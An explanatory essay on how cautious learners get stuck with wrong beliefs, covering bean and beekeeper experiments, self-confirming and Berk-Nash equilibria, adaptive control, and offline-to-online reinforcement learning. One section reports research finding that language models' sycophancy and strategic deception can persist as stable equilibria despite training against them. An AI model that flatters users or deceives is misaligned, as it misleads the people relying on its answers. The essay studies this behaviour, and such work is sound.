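*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) reports a test of whether people learn less about things they avoid. Eighty-eight students played a computer game, BeanFest, in which they chose whether to eat beans that varied in shape and number of speckles. Good beans added 10 units of energy and bad ones took away 10, but the students saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. After meeting 36 different beans three times each, they classified beans as good or bad without feedback. They correctly classified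 77% of the bad beans they had met before, but only 61% of the good ones.

People may pay more attention to bad outcomes, so Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate that explanation from avoidance. Half of the 208 students were told what each bean would have done even when they turned it down. In that group, the difference in learning between good and bad beans disappeared, but it remained large in the group that had to choose a bean to learn its value. Extra attention to losses should have affected both groups. In another experiment, good beans added 10 points and bad beans took away only 2, which encouraged students to take more chances. Students accepted 73% of the beans, compared with 63% when the values were reversed, and the difference in learning was smaller.

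Full feedback did not remove every kind of caution. When Fazio and colleagues showed students new beans, the students tended to call them bad, even when the beans were equally similar to good and bad ones. This happened with and without full feedback, so some of people's pessimism about unfamiliar things must come from something other than missing feedback.

Rich and Gureckis report that the original hot stove effect, with a single option that sometimes gives bad results, is surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory. They found a stronger effect when people had to work out which features of an option mattered. In their experiment, 101 online participants played beekeepers who could harvest honey from a hive or leave it alone. The bees differed in four features, such as stripes and number of wings, and the quarter of varieties with a particular combination of two features were dangerous.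 Harvesting from a friendly hive added 2 cents to the participant's bonus, and harvesting from a dangerous one subtracted 10 cents.

Suppose the dangerous bees are the striped ones with double wings. A participant who gets stung may conclude that all striped bees are dangerous and avoid them. Half of them are friendly, but the participant never finds out. Every variety gives the same result each time, so the mistake isn't due to bad luck. Participants who learned about a hive only by harvesting made the right choice in 71.5% of the final test trials, compared with 81.5% for those who also learned about the hives they avoided. They also estimated that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, compared with 28.2% in the other group and the true 25%, although the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. The more accurate group did not earn significantly more, partly because a few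 of its members harvested nearly everything and got stung often.

Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a standard computer model of how people form categories. The model settled into avoiding some friendly bees when it received feedback only on the hives it approached, but not when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives. The false belief persisted because it determined which hives the model learned about, not just because data was scarce.

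Psychologists call the formation of such a stable false belief a "learning trap". Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied this trap in a series of experiments in *The limits of learning*. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) report in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* that fewer than 25% of participants learned the full two-feature rule when they had to approach a bee to get feedback. De Leeuw and colleagues replicated one of Rich and Gureckis's results with new data in 2021.

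Li and colleagues then reversed the payoffs for some of their 215 participants, so that three-quarters of the bees were dangerous. Participants who got feedback only by approaching were now much more likely to learn the full rule. Li and colleagues attribute this to the extra attention people pay to losses, but the asymmetry in the hot stove effect could also explain it. When most bees are dangerous, someone who relies on only one feature approaches some dangerous bees by mistake, and the stings are evidence that the rule is too simple. People get no such evidence when most bees are friendly, because the same kind of rule leads them to avoid friendly bees.

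Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, let trapped learners observe a partner who used the best rule. Some escaped, but most did not, largely because they had trouble working out the rule from the partner's choices. Young children are better than adults at avoiding the trap. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies in which preschoolers and early school-age children explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the task better. Exploring in such tasks can also bring more losses, which adults mostly chose to avoid.

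## Where learning comes to rest with wrong beliefs

The robot that takes the corridor every day has reached a resting point. Given its models, the corridor is the best choice, and using it produces no data that contradict the models. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Pierpaolo Battigalli described the idea in his 1987 undergraduate thesis, calling it "conjectural equilibrium", and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined it independently in 1993. Later work examined how caution affects where learning can stop. More caution often adds resting points, but this depends on what the agent is cautious about.

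### Beliefs that the evidence never contradicts

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, every player does the best they can given correct beliefs about the others. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players still do the best they can given their beliefs, but those beliefs only have to agree with what each player observes. Correct beliefs always agree with observation, so every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. But some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria, because a player may be wrong about the results of actions they never take.

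An agent doesn't have to be pessimistic to get stuck with wrong beliefs. Suppose a robot is ambiguity-neutral, meaning it averages over its models instead of looking at the worst one. If it is sure that the ramp succeeds 75% of the time, it will stay in the corridor forever. If it spreads its belief evenly from 75% to 90%, it expects an 82.5% success rate and takes the ramp. The max-min robot stays in the corridor in both cases, because its worst model puts the ramp at 75%. Pessimism therefore increases the number of beliefs that can keep an agent stuck.

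### A game with rising stakes

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, turned this observation into a theorem, which they illustrate with a game. Imagine a large population of players who each meet a new, randomly drawn opponent in every round. A player has three options:

- The outside option pays 1 + ε, where ε is between 0 and 0.5. The examples below use ε = 0.25, so it pays 1.25.
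- In the low-stakes game, the player and the opponent each choose heads or tails. The player gets 2 if the choices match and 1 if they don't.
- The high-stakes game has the same rules, but a match pays 4 and a mismatch pays 0.

The opponent's interests are exactly opposed to the player's. Players see their own payoffs, so they learn how opponents behave in the games they play, but they learn nothing when they take the outside option.

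An ambiguity-neutral player can come to rest only in the high-stakes game. If the player thinks that a share q of opponents choose heads there, heads is worth 4q and tails is worth 4(1 − q), so the better of the two is worth at least 2. By the same reasoning, the low-stakes game is worth at least 1.5, so the outside option is never the best choice. A player who stays in the low-stakes game eventually learns what opponents do there. At a resting point, opponents must split evenly between heads and tails, because if most of them chose heads, every player would choose heads too, and the opponents would switch to tails. The low-stakes game therefore has an average payoff of 1.5, and the player switches to the high-stakes game because they expect at least 2 from it.

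Battigalli and colleagues use a "smooth" criterion to describe players between neutral and max-min. The player computes the expected payoff U under each model, converts it to −e^(−αU), averages over the models, and converts the result back to a payoff. Here α measures aversion to ambiguity. When α is near zero, the criterion is close to an ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the max-min rule.

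Suppose the player suspects that either all opponents choose heads or all choose tails, and considers the two equally likely. An untried game with payoffs x and y is then worth

$$M(\alpha,x,y)=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{e^{-\alpha x}+e^{-\alpha y}}{2}\right)$$

Battigalli and colleagues prove that no other belief makes an untried game less attractive to an ambiguity-averse player, so these values determine where such a player can stop learning while still holding wrong beliefs.

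| Aversion | Low-stakes game, untried | High-stakes game, untried | Where the player can come to rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.50 | 2.00 | High stakes |
| α = 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.13 | Low or high stakes |
| α = 3 | 1.21 | 0.23 | Outside, low or high stakes |
| Max-min | 1 | 0 | Outside, low or high stakes |

At α = 0.5, a player who has played the low-stakes game for a long time knows that it pays 1.5. The high-stakes game would pay 2, but the player values it at only 1.13 and never tries it. The same player would not stay outside, which pays 1.25, because they value the low-stakes game at 1.44 even before trying it. A player can get stuck outside only when α reaches about 2.4, roughly nine times the 0.26 at which a player can get stuck in the low-stakes game.

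A max-min player compares 1.25 with worst cases of 1 and 0, and so stays outside forever, however small ε is. Someone who has only ever stayed outside treats every possible mix of opponents as plausible, including the true one, so the player's set of models is not the cause.

### Why aversion adds resting points

The general theorem is that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as players become more averse to ambiguity. The proof takes one line. Let s* be the strategy that a player has long used and s any other strategy. U(s*) is the true expected payoff of s*, and V is the value that a less or a more averse player gives to a strategy. Then

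$$V_{\text{more}}(s^*)=U(s^*)=V_{\text{less}}(s^*)\;\ge\;V_{\text{less}}(s)\;\ge\;V_{\text{more}}(s)$$

The equalities hold because the player has learned what s* yields, so no ambiguity about it remains. The first inequality holds because s* was already the best choice for the less averse player, and the second because extra aversion can only lower the value of something uncertain. So s* is also the best choice for the more averse player.

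The proof requires that players observe their own payoffs. If players in the same game never learned what they had earned, then of the three options, all but the outside option, which pays a fixed amount, would stay as uncertain as they were at the start. A max-min player could settle only on the outside option, which a neutral player never settles on, so extra aversion would replace one set of resting points with another.

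Battigalli and colleagues also identify a condition under which aversion makes no difference. If players observe their payoffs, and what they learn about their opponents doesn't depend on their own choice, then every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. For instance, someone might post the results of both games where all players can see them. Fazio and colleagues' bean game worked this way for the students who got full feedback.

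The theorem concerns which resting points are possible, not how likely players are to reach each one. Even a max-min player who happens to have experience of the high-stakes game can keep playing it. Fudenberg and Levine studied populations in which players experiment when young and then settle down. Battigalli and colleagues conjecture that ambiguity-averse players would stop experimenting, and therefore learning, sooner because they tend to avoid the options worth testing.

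### Could the player flip a coin?

The max-min player seems to have overlooked the option of entering the high-stakes game and letting a fair coin decide between heads and tails. Whatever the opponents do, the choices match half the time, so the expected payoff is 2 under every model in the player's set. A max-min player who could do this would never settle for 1.25 or 1.5.

Battigalli and colleagues reply that the player would not follow the coin. Once it lands on heads, choosing heads in the high-stakes game has a worst case of 0, so the player would rather take the outside option. A neutral player would be willing to follow the coin, because flipping it can be optimal for them only if both sides are equally good. The cautious player needs a device that makes the choice irrevocably, and they argue that any such device should appear in the rules of the game. They accept that if players can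 commit to any randomisation and can observe their payoffs, aversion to ambiguity no longer affects the set of equilibria.

This reply is more convincing for people than for software, since a programmer can write an agent that always follows the output of its random number generator. But being able to randomise wouldn't lead the delivery robot to take the ramp. Tossing a coin helps in the matching game because heads wins exactly when tails loses. The corridor and the ramp don't offset each other in this way. If the robot takes the ramp on a fraction p of days, its worst expected success rate is 0.80 − 0.05p, which is highest when p is zero.

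A more important limit for robots is that the theorem covers players who choose a whole plan at once, whereas most robots act step by step. *Ambiguity Attitudes and Self-Confirming Equilibrium in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with several moves in which greater aversion removes an equilibrium. A player who tries something new may have to act again later, and a change in aversion can change what the player expects to do then, which can make the new option look better. The theorem still holds if no player moves more than once along any path of play. In all the sequential games the paper considers, the outcomes that are possible with neutral players are also possible with averse ones.

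### When no model is right

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study learners whose models may all be wrong. The name combines John Nash's with that of the statistician Robert Berk, who studied in 1966 what a Bayesian learner ends up believing in this situation. Broadly, its beliefs concentrate on the models closest to the truth in KL divergence. Esponda and Pouzo extended this idea to learners whose actions determine their data. If π(a) is the share of the time that the learner takes action a, Q is the true distribution of results and Q with the subscript θ is the distribution under model θ, the distance that matters is

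$$K(\pi,\theta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a),\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner believes only in models that minimise K, and every action it takes is optimal given those beliefs. An action the learner never takes has π(a) = 0, so a model's errors about that action don't increase K, however large they are.

Suppose every model in the robot's set now assumes that the ramp succeeds 10 percentage points less often than the corridor, but the corridor's rate can differ from model to model. In case A the true rates are 80% for the corridor and 95% for the ramp, so no model is right. A robot that uses only the corridor settles on the model with rates of 80% for the corridor and 70% for the ramp. This model fits the log perfectly, K is zero, and the robot has no reason to leave the corridor.

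Now suppose the operators sometimes send the robot up the ramp. No model can match both rates, so the robot settles on a compromise that depends on how often it uses each route.

| Share of trips on the ramp | Corridor rate in the best model (true rate 80%) | Ramp rate in the best model (true rate 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% |
| One in ten | 82% | 72% |
| Half | 89% | 79% |

Experience of the ramp makes the robot's belief about the corridor less accurate. Left to itself, the robot would still choose the corridor in all three cases, because no model rates the ramp above the corridor. But anyone who compared the predictions with the log would now see a large mismatch on the ramp.

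One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples also shows that wrong beliefs can persist despite plenty of experience. An instructor praises or criticises a student after each performance. The student's performances vary at random and the comments have no effect on them, but the instructor assumes that each performance will equal the previous one plus the effect of the comment. If the instructor criticises below-average performances and praises the others, and performances follow a standard normal distribution, the student improves by about 0.8 on average after criticism and gets worse by about 0.8 after praise, because extreme performances tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Under the instructor's assumption, the best-fitting model is one in which the comments cause both changes, and more trials would not correct this error.

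Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But it may not settle down. In a case Yaw Nyarko studied in 1991, a monopolist with a misspecified model of demand had no single price at which its learning could come to rest. A learner that always optimises exactly may also be unable to reach some Berk-Nash equilibria. Esponda and Pouzo prove that learners can reach any given equilibrium if they consider only the current period and make small mistakes that die out over time.

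### When the agent suspects its models

Esponda and Pouzo's learners act as though one of their models were right. The players in the rising-stakes game fear ambiguity but don't suspect that the true model is outside their set. Formenti combines the two problems, with players who hold a set of models and may also fear that all of them are wrong. At a resting point, each model in the set must agree with everything the player observes, but the set doesn't have to include the true model. The delivery robot fits this definition because all its models are right about the corridor, even if they are all wrong about the ramp.

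In line with the earlier results, Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of resting points or leaves it unchanged, because players' observations rule out more models. The effect of aversion is less straightforward. In one of Formenti's examples, making a player more averse eliminates a resting point.

In this example, a player chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The risky action pays 1 if the opponent plays left and 0 if the opponent plays right, while the safe action always pays 0.5. Opponents always play left, and the player has seen this. The player nevertheless considers other models, in which the opponent plays left with some probability p, and adds a penalty of λ(1 − p)² for moving away from the evidence. The risky action is then worth

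$$\min_{0\le p\le 1}\;\big[\,p+\lambda(1-p)^2\,\big]$$

A smaller λ lowers the penalty on distant models, so it represents more fear. With λ = 1, the minimum is at p = 0.5 and the risky action is worth 0.75, so the player keeps taking it. With λ = 0.25, the minimum is at p = 0 and the risky action is worth only 0.25, so the player switches to the safe action and gets a payoff of 0.5 instead of 1.

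The 2015 proof breaks down here because it relies on the familiar action having a fixed value. A player who fears misspecification can doubt even a long and consistent record. Formenti shows that two conditions together restore the result:

- Players observe their own payoffs, which was already true in the example.
- When players evaluate an action, they consider only alternative models that predict the same observations for that action as the model they started from.

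Under these restrictive conditions, every alternative model gives the familiar action the same expected payoff, so fear of model errors can't lower its value. Formenti points out that such players behave as if they no longer feared errors in their individual models, and only ambiguity between the models still affects their choices.

The effect of extra caution therefore depends on where the designers apply it. Widening the ramp's range only gives the robot more reason to stay in the corridor. Suppose the designers instead leave the ramp's range unchanged and have the robot treat its corridor log as less reliable, so that the corridor's range becomes 70–80%. The corridor's worst case, 70%, is then below the ramp's 75%, so the robot would take the ramp. This would reveal the opportunity in case A and expose the robot to the hazard in case B.

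### An application to language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk-Nash ideas to large language models. They ask why behaviours such as sycophancy, where a model agrees with users who are wrong, persist despite training against them. In their account, a model might treat approval as if it were accuracy. The approval that flattering answers receive would then appear to confirm that they were correct.

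Their theorems concern an idealised learner with a stated set of world models. Building on later work by Esponda and Pouzo, they prove that sycophancy can be a stable equilibrium or part of a repeating cycle, depending on the rewards. Strategic deception can persist even when the objective penalties for it are high. They also varied the rewards in experiments on models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and found that safe behaviour occurred only within limited regions, as their theory predicted. These results support the predictions about behaviour but are weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because a language model could behave this way without holding the beliefs that the theory attributes to it.

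### The same problem in control engineering

Engineers studied this problem before economists named it. An adaptive controller estimates how a system works while running it. A common approach, called certainty equivalence, is to pick the model that best fits the data so far and act as if it were true. Petr Mandl showed in 1974 that the estimates converge to the truth if the candidate models can always be distinguished from the data, whatever the controller does. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, showed that without this condition the estimate still converges, but possibly to a wrong model. The only guarantee is that the wrong model and the true one predict the same behaviour under the control rule the controller ends up using.

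A drone that tries to stay on course shows how wrong such a model can be. Let x be its deviation from the course and u the steering command, and suppose the next deviation is ax + bu plus a random gust. The controller wants to keep the average of x² + u² low. It believes that a = 1, so deviations persist until it steers against them, and that b = 1. The best rule under this model is u = −0.618x, with which the controller expects each deviation to shrink to 1 − 0.618 = 0.382 of its size.

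In reality, a = −0.236 and b = −1. Deviations would mostly disappear without steering, and the steering works backwards. Under the controller's rule, the next deviation is (−0.236 + 0.618)x, which is also 0.382x. The controller's observations therefore match its predictions exactly, including an average cost of 1.62 (in units of the gusts' variance). With the right model, it could have achieved 1.03. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) explains that this ambiguity arises under every rule that makes the steering a fixed multiple of the deviation.

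The errors that survive in this way can make the controller underestimate how well it could do, but never overestimate it. At a resting point, the wrong model correctly predicts the reward for the controller's policy, and the controller thinks that policy is the best available. Its estimate of the best possible reward is therefore what its own policy really earns, which can't exceed what the best policy would earn. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as a bias towards models with lower optimal rewards, and *Optimistic World Models* (2026) finds the same problem in current methods that learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The hot stove effect produces the same kind of underestimate, but here it arises even though the controller has no worst-case rule.

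Some errors of this kind do no damage. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) calls an error "invisible" if it doesn't change the data under the best control rule, and examines when invisible errors are also harmless. Suppose the drone's controller has to minimize only x², with no penalty for steering. The best rule is then to cancel each deviation completely, with u = −(a/b)x, so the controller needs only the ratio of a to b. If its model sets both to 1 when both are really 2, it still steers perfectly, and its own data will never reveal the error.

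## When an undiscovered error does harm

The drone in the last example steers perfectly with a wrong model. An error the agent never encounters does no damage as long as the agent's situation, goals and policy all stay the same and missed improvements don't count as damage, but these conditions often don't hold.

### The case for leaving such errors alone

The robot's predictions for the corridor are accurate. In case B, the ramp succeeds only 30% of the time, so a robot that knew this would take the corridor too. Staying off the ramp also rules out permanent damage there, and Cohen and Hutter prove that a version of this protection holds for an agent that can hand decisions to a mentor. Looking for the error would mean giving up some of that safety to correct a belief that never affects what the robot does.

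Theory supports this view for short periods. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies an agent that starts with a fixed dataset and then makes further choices. One benchmark is the reward the agent would have received by choosing options in the same proportions as in the data. In the earlier example, where action X has 400 trials and action Y has 4, the pessimistic rule falls short of this benchmark by at most about 0.05 units per decision, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An optimistic agent may try Y first and can fall short by about 0.5 units on that decision.

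A lemma by Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, indicates how far an agent can change its behaviour before hidden errors matter. It concerns the critic, the part of a learning agent that estimates the value of each action. Let e be the size of the critic's error, Q_max the largest possible value, and d and d′ the shares of time that an old and a new policy spend on each state-action pair. Then

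$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{d'}[e]\big|\;\le\;2\,Q_{\max}\,\lVert d-d'\rVert_1$$

The last term adds up the differences between the two sets of shares. If the new policy spends 5% of its time in places the old one never visited and otherwise behaves the same, the differences add up to 0.1, and the average error can rise by at most 0.2 Q_max. So a critic that is accurate for the old policy stays fairly accurate for a similar one, however large its errors are elsewhere.

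Cho and colleagues have to assume that a small change in policy causes only a small change in where the agent goes, at least near the old policy. A trap breaks this assumption, because one different action can determine everything that happens afterwards.

### A loss that never appears in the log

In case A, the robot loses 0.15 successful deliveries a day for as long as it operates. A hundred robots with the same models would lose about 5,500 deliveries a year, and none would collect any evidence of the loss, because they would all avoid the ramp.

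A missed gain is arguably not a harm when the task is delivering parcels, but that is harder to argue in medicine. If a cautious program keeps recommending a treatment that cures 80% of patients when an untried one would cure 95%, 15 more patients in every hundred stay ill.

The theoretical case for pessimism also weakens as the agent makes more decisions. Sentenac and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule's worst-case loss, compared with always choosing the best option, grows in proportion to the number of decisions. In their construction, the best option has the fewest trials, and every other option gives a fixed reward. If the agent doesn't pick the best option in the first round, it never does. With four trials of that option, the expected loss is at least 0.07 units per decision, however long the agent runs. An optimistic agent's worst-case total loss grows only with the square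 root of the number of decisions, so its average loss shrinks towards zero. But the theory assumes there are no traps, so a bad choice never loses more than one round's reward.

### When the familiar option disappears

Suppose that in case B the corridor closes for 20 days of building work. The robot takes the ramp, expecting at least 15 successful deliveries, but makes about 6.

How much of this shortfall is due to the model error depends on the alternatives. If the ramp is the only other route, a robot with a correct model would have taken it too, and the error matters mainly because the operators had no reason to prepare anything better. If a porter could make the deliveries with a 70% success rate, the max-min rule would still select the ramp, because the ramp's worst predicted rate is 75%. The error would then mean 0.4 fewer successful deliveries a day, or 8 fewer over the whole closure.

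The way a pessimistic agent chooses makes this kind of surprise worse. If v is the known value of its best familiar option, it switches to a new action b only if

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(b,P)\;>\;v$$

The cautious agent tries a new action only when every model in its set rates that action above the familiar one. If one of the models is right, this rule is a strong safeguard, because switching can only improve the expected result. If all the models are wrong in the same direction, their agreement offers no protection, and a monitor that raises an alarm when they disagree about whether to switch would not go off.

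The first evidence of the error can therefore come with the first harm. Suppose the robot falls off the ramp and breaks whenever a trip fails. The chance of this is 25% or less under every model, but the true chance is 70%, so the robot may not survive its first trip.

Choosing among several untried options makes an overestimate more likely. Suppose the robot has five untried routes, each with a true success rate of 60%. The lowest prediction for each route averages 50%, a safety margin of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across routes. If these variations are independent and normally distributed, the lowest prediction for any given route is too high 16% of the time. But the robot takes the route whose lowest prediction is highest, and that prediction is too high 58% of the time.

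### A new goal or a different degree of caution

The robot can end up on the ramp even if the corridor stays open. Suppose the operators want faster deliveries and raise the reward for using the ramp, which is the faster route, from 1 to 1.2 per delivery. The ramp's worst predicted value rises to 0.90, while the corridor is still worth 0.80, so the robot switches to the ramp. In case B it then earns only 0.36 a day. Moving the robot's starting point to the foot of the ramp could also make it switch if the detour to the corridor made some deliveries late.

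The robot can also go up the ramp if its caution changes. As the previous section showed, this happens if it averages over its models instead of using the worst one, or if it becomes more cautious about its corridor log.

A new goal can expose an error even if the agent never enters a new state. The model that had the drone's steering backwards still correctly predicted an average squared deviation of 1.17 under the old rule. Suppose the drone's owners now remove the penalty for steering. Under the wrong model, the best rule is u = −x, which should cancel each deviation and reduce the average to 1.00. In reality, 76% of each deviation remains, and the average rises to 2.40. A controller with the correct model would have achieved 1.00.

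### Evidence from fine-tuning

Researchers often reduce an agent's caution on purpose. In offline-to-online fine-tuning, they train the agent pessimistically on a fixed dataset, then let it keep learning in the environment with less pessimism or none. Performance often drops sharply when the online phase begins.

One cause is a sudden change in the critic's estimates. Conservative Q-learning, a common method for the offline stage, lowers the estimated values of actions that are missing from the data. When ordinary training takes over, the estimates can jump, especially for the missing actions, and destabilise the policy (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*). *Cal-QL* (2023) describes a similar dip in performance, which lasts until the estimates reach the range of the true values.

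Errors about unvisited states can cause the same kind of drop. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, point out that pessimistic training lowers values only in states that appear in the data. In their toy example, the agent starts in a state that appears in the data, and one of its actions leads to a state that doesn't. The critic's value for the second state is far too high because it was initialized arbitrarily. The agent behaves well until it reaches that state while exploring. It then raises its estimate of the action that led there and keeps going back until enough poor results have corrected the error.

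*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested what happens when the task itself changes. The experiment used two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a one-legged jumper called Hopper. Each robot had two datasets, one from an untrained controller and one from a controller's training up to a medium level. From the policies trained on each dataset, the researchers picked an optimistic one, with a high predicted reward, and a pessimistic one, with low model uncertainty. They chose both before seeing the new task, then fine-tuned each in the same way for 100,000 steps.

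The researchers kept the task the same in half of the tests. In the other half, they raised gravity from 9.8 to 11.5, increased friction by 20%, added noise, and changed the rewards for moving forward and saving effort. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

| Robot and data | Same task, pessimistic | Same task, optimistic | Changed task, pessimistic | Changed task, optimistic |
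|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, untrained | 56.1 | 48.4 | 12.8 | 57.6 |
| HalfCheetah, up to medium | 85.9 | 56.2 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Hopper, untrained | 100.6 | 45.7 | 31.6 | 74.2 |
| Hopper, up to medium | 102.2 | 78.6 | 37.7 | 86.5 |
| Mean | 86.2 | 57.2 | 33.8 | 68.2 |

The pessimistic policy did better in all four settings when the task stayed the same and worse in all four when it changed, although one of those differences was only 1.5 points. This is good evidence that the best degree of caution depends on whether the task will change. It is weaker evidence about hidden errors, because the new gravity made the models wrong everywhere, including in familiar states. The optimistic policies also scored higher on the changed task than on the original one in three of the four settings, which a lack of caution doesn't obviously explain.

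Keeping an agent pessimistic during fine-tuning can also hurt its performance. Cho and colleagues compared methods on six simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. On two kitchen tasks, standard conservative Q-learning finished with scores of 0.44 and 0.40 out of 1, while their own method scored 1.00 and 0.81. Their method keeps the policy close to its pretrained version at first, gradually loosens that constraint, and uses at most a small part of the conservative penalty. On two maze tasks, the methods finished within 0.05 of each other. They chose their method's settings separately for each task, which probably helped it. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that a critic carried over from offline training stays considerably biased during fine-tuning, and that a newly started one is more accurate.

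But caution did steady the agents in the early stages. When Cho and colleagues left out the tie to the pretrained policy, performance collapsed early on all three tasks in this test. Wang and colleagues found that a pessimistic algorithm called InAC largely avoided the drop when they kept using it during fine-tuning, but improved slowly. When they switched to a standard algorithm without this pessimism, performance fell to near-random levels on two of three simulated robots before recovering, and in some settings it ended up well above InAC's. Extreme pessimism did not prevent the drop. When the algorithm always used the lowest of ten critics' estimates, performance on two of the robots fell quickly and had not recovered after 700,000 steps.

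In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that caution in offline training makes later learning more dangerous. They trained a language model on preference data at three levels of conservatism, which set how tightly the training held the model to its original behaviour. They then trained each version to score well with a learned reward model, and measured that version's true accuracy on school maths problems. Their damage score measures how far the learned reward rose above the true accuracy over time, after rescaling both by their starting values. The scores were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the least to the most conservative version.

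This is weak evidence. Three unrelated results would fall in increasing order one time in six by chance, so the ordering can't support the significance level below 5% that Sahoo and colleagues report. They define the gap as learned reward minus true accuracy, so a mostly negative gap means that the learned reward was mostly below accuracy, but they read it as a sign that the learned reward was too high. The conservatism setting also changed the penalty in the later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the offline stage. They explain the result by saying that conservative training makes the model's answers less varied, but entropy, a standard measure of this variety, was nearly identical at all three levels. Their proof implies that entropy should rise with conservatism, the opposite of what they set out to show. The robot experiments are more reliable, and they mostly show that caution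 protects agents early in fine-tuning and holds them back later.

### When people trust the record

Operators who have watched the robot for ten years without a surprise may come to trust its whole model. After 3,000 trips through the corridor without an accident, they can be 95% confident that the accident rate there is below about 0.1% per trip, but the log contains no evidence about the ramp.

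The mistake is understandable, because a good record is often a reason to trust a source. If a simulator had predicted the success rates of both routes before the robot used either, an accurate forecast for the corridor would be some evidence that the simulator was sound. But if the operators fitted the model to the corridor log, its agreement with that log is no reason to trust its prediction for the ramp.

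A policy's good performance can be a poor guide to how it will perform after a change. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned policies that had learned from data of different quality. On HalfCheetah, the better policies suffered larger drops in performance, partly because they had further to fall. On the other two robots, performance dropped to near-random levels whether the policy had started out well or badly.

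Misplaced trust can also lead people to remove safeguards. Suppose the operators have been paying the porter to stand by in case the corridor closes. After ten years without a surprise, they may decide this is a waste of money, since the porter succeeds 70% of the time and the model predicts at least 75% on the ramp. If the corridor then closes, they will discover that the model is wrong about the ramp when nobody is available to take over the deliveries.

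## Checking the models against data from other policies

If the porter has ever taken a trolley up the ramp, the operators may already have evidence about it. They can compare the porter's log with the robot's models without sending the robot up the ramp. As calculated earlier, about 12 ramp trips would be enough to detect the hazard in case B and about 300 to detect the opportunity in case A, if the porter is as likely to succeed as the robot would be.

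Using such data adds no new risk only because somebody else has already taken the risk. In case B, 12 trips up the ramp include about eight failures, which the porter had to deal with. Hospitals have records of harmful treatments because patients received them, and banks have records of bad loans because they lost money on them. People also avoid actions that look dangerous, so other actors' records often contain little data from the places that a cautious agent avoids.

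### Importance weighting

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from records that another policy produced. A standard method is importance weighting, which gives each recorded reward a weight equal to the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability. If π is the new policy, μ the old one, and s, a and r the state, action and reward in each of n records, the estimate is

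$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\;r_i$$

Suppose another robot chooses its route at random each day, taking the ramp with probability 10%, and the operators want to evaluate a policy that takes it 30% of the time. Each ramp trip gets a weight of 3 and each corridor trip a weight of 7/9. In case B, 1,000 days of records contain about 30 successes on the ramp and 720 in the corridor, so the estimated success rate is (3 × 30 + 7/9 × 720)/1,000 = 0.65. In case A, there are about 95 successes on the ramp, and the estimate is 0.845. In each case, the estimate matches the new policy's true success rate.

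The method works because the old policy takes each action with probability μ, which cancels the μ in the weight and leaves the action's average reward times the new policy's probability of taking it. For the μs to cancel, the old policy must have a positive probability of taking every action that the new policy might take in the same situation, as Li (2026) states formally in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*. Statisticians call this condition overlap.

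If days differed only in which of the two routes was taken, the operators could simply compute a success rate for each route. Weighting is more useful when every day is different, because it requires only the old policy's probabilities of choosing the actions it took, not a separate success rate for each situation.

Operators can also use the weights to check a model directly. A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction for the new policy and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded actions. In case B, a model that puts the ramp at 75% predicts 0.785 for the new policy. The correction of 0.1 × 3 × (0.30 − 0.75) = −0.135 lowers the estimate to the true 0.65. A correction far from zero is evidence that the model is wrong about the results of some action the new policy would take.

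Li tested this on simulated AI agents that chose between software tools for tasks such as closing support tickets. When conditions had changed since the model's training, the model's predictions alone were off by an average of 0.095, on a scale where a completed task earns 1 before deductions. Correcting them with new records reduced the average error to 0.023. In another test, with a simpler type of model, the correction raised the error from 0.014 to 0.027. Weighting adds noise, so it can make a good prediction worse.

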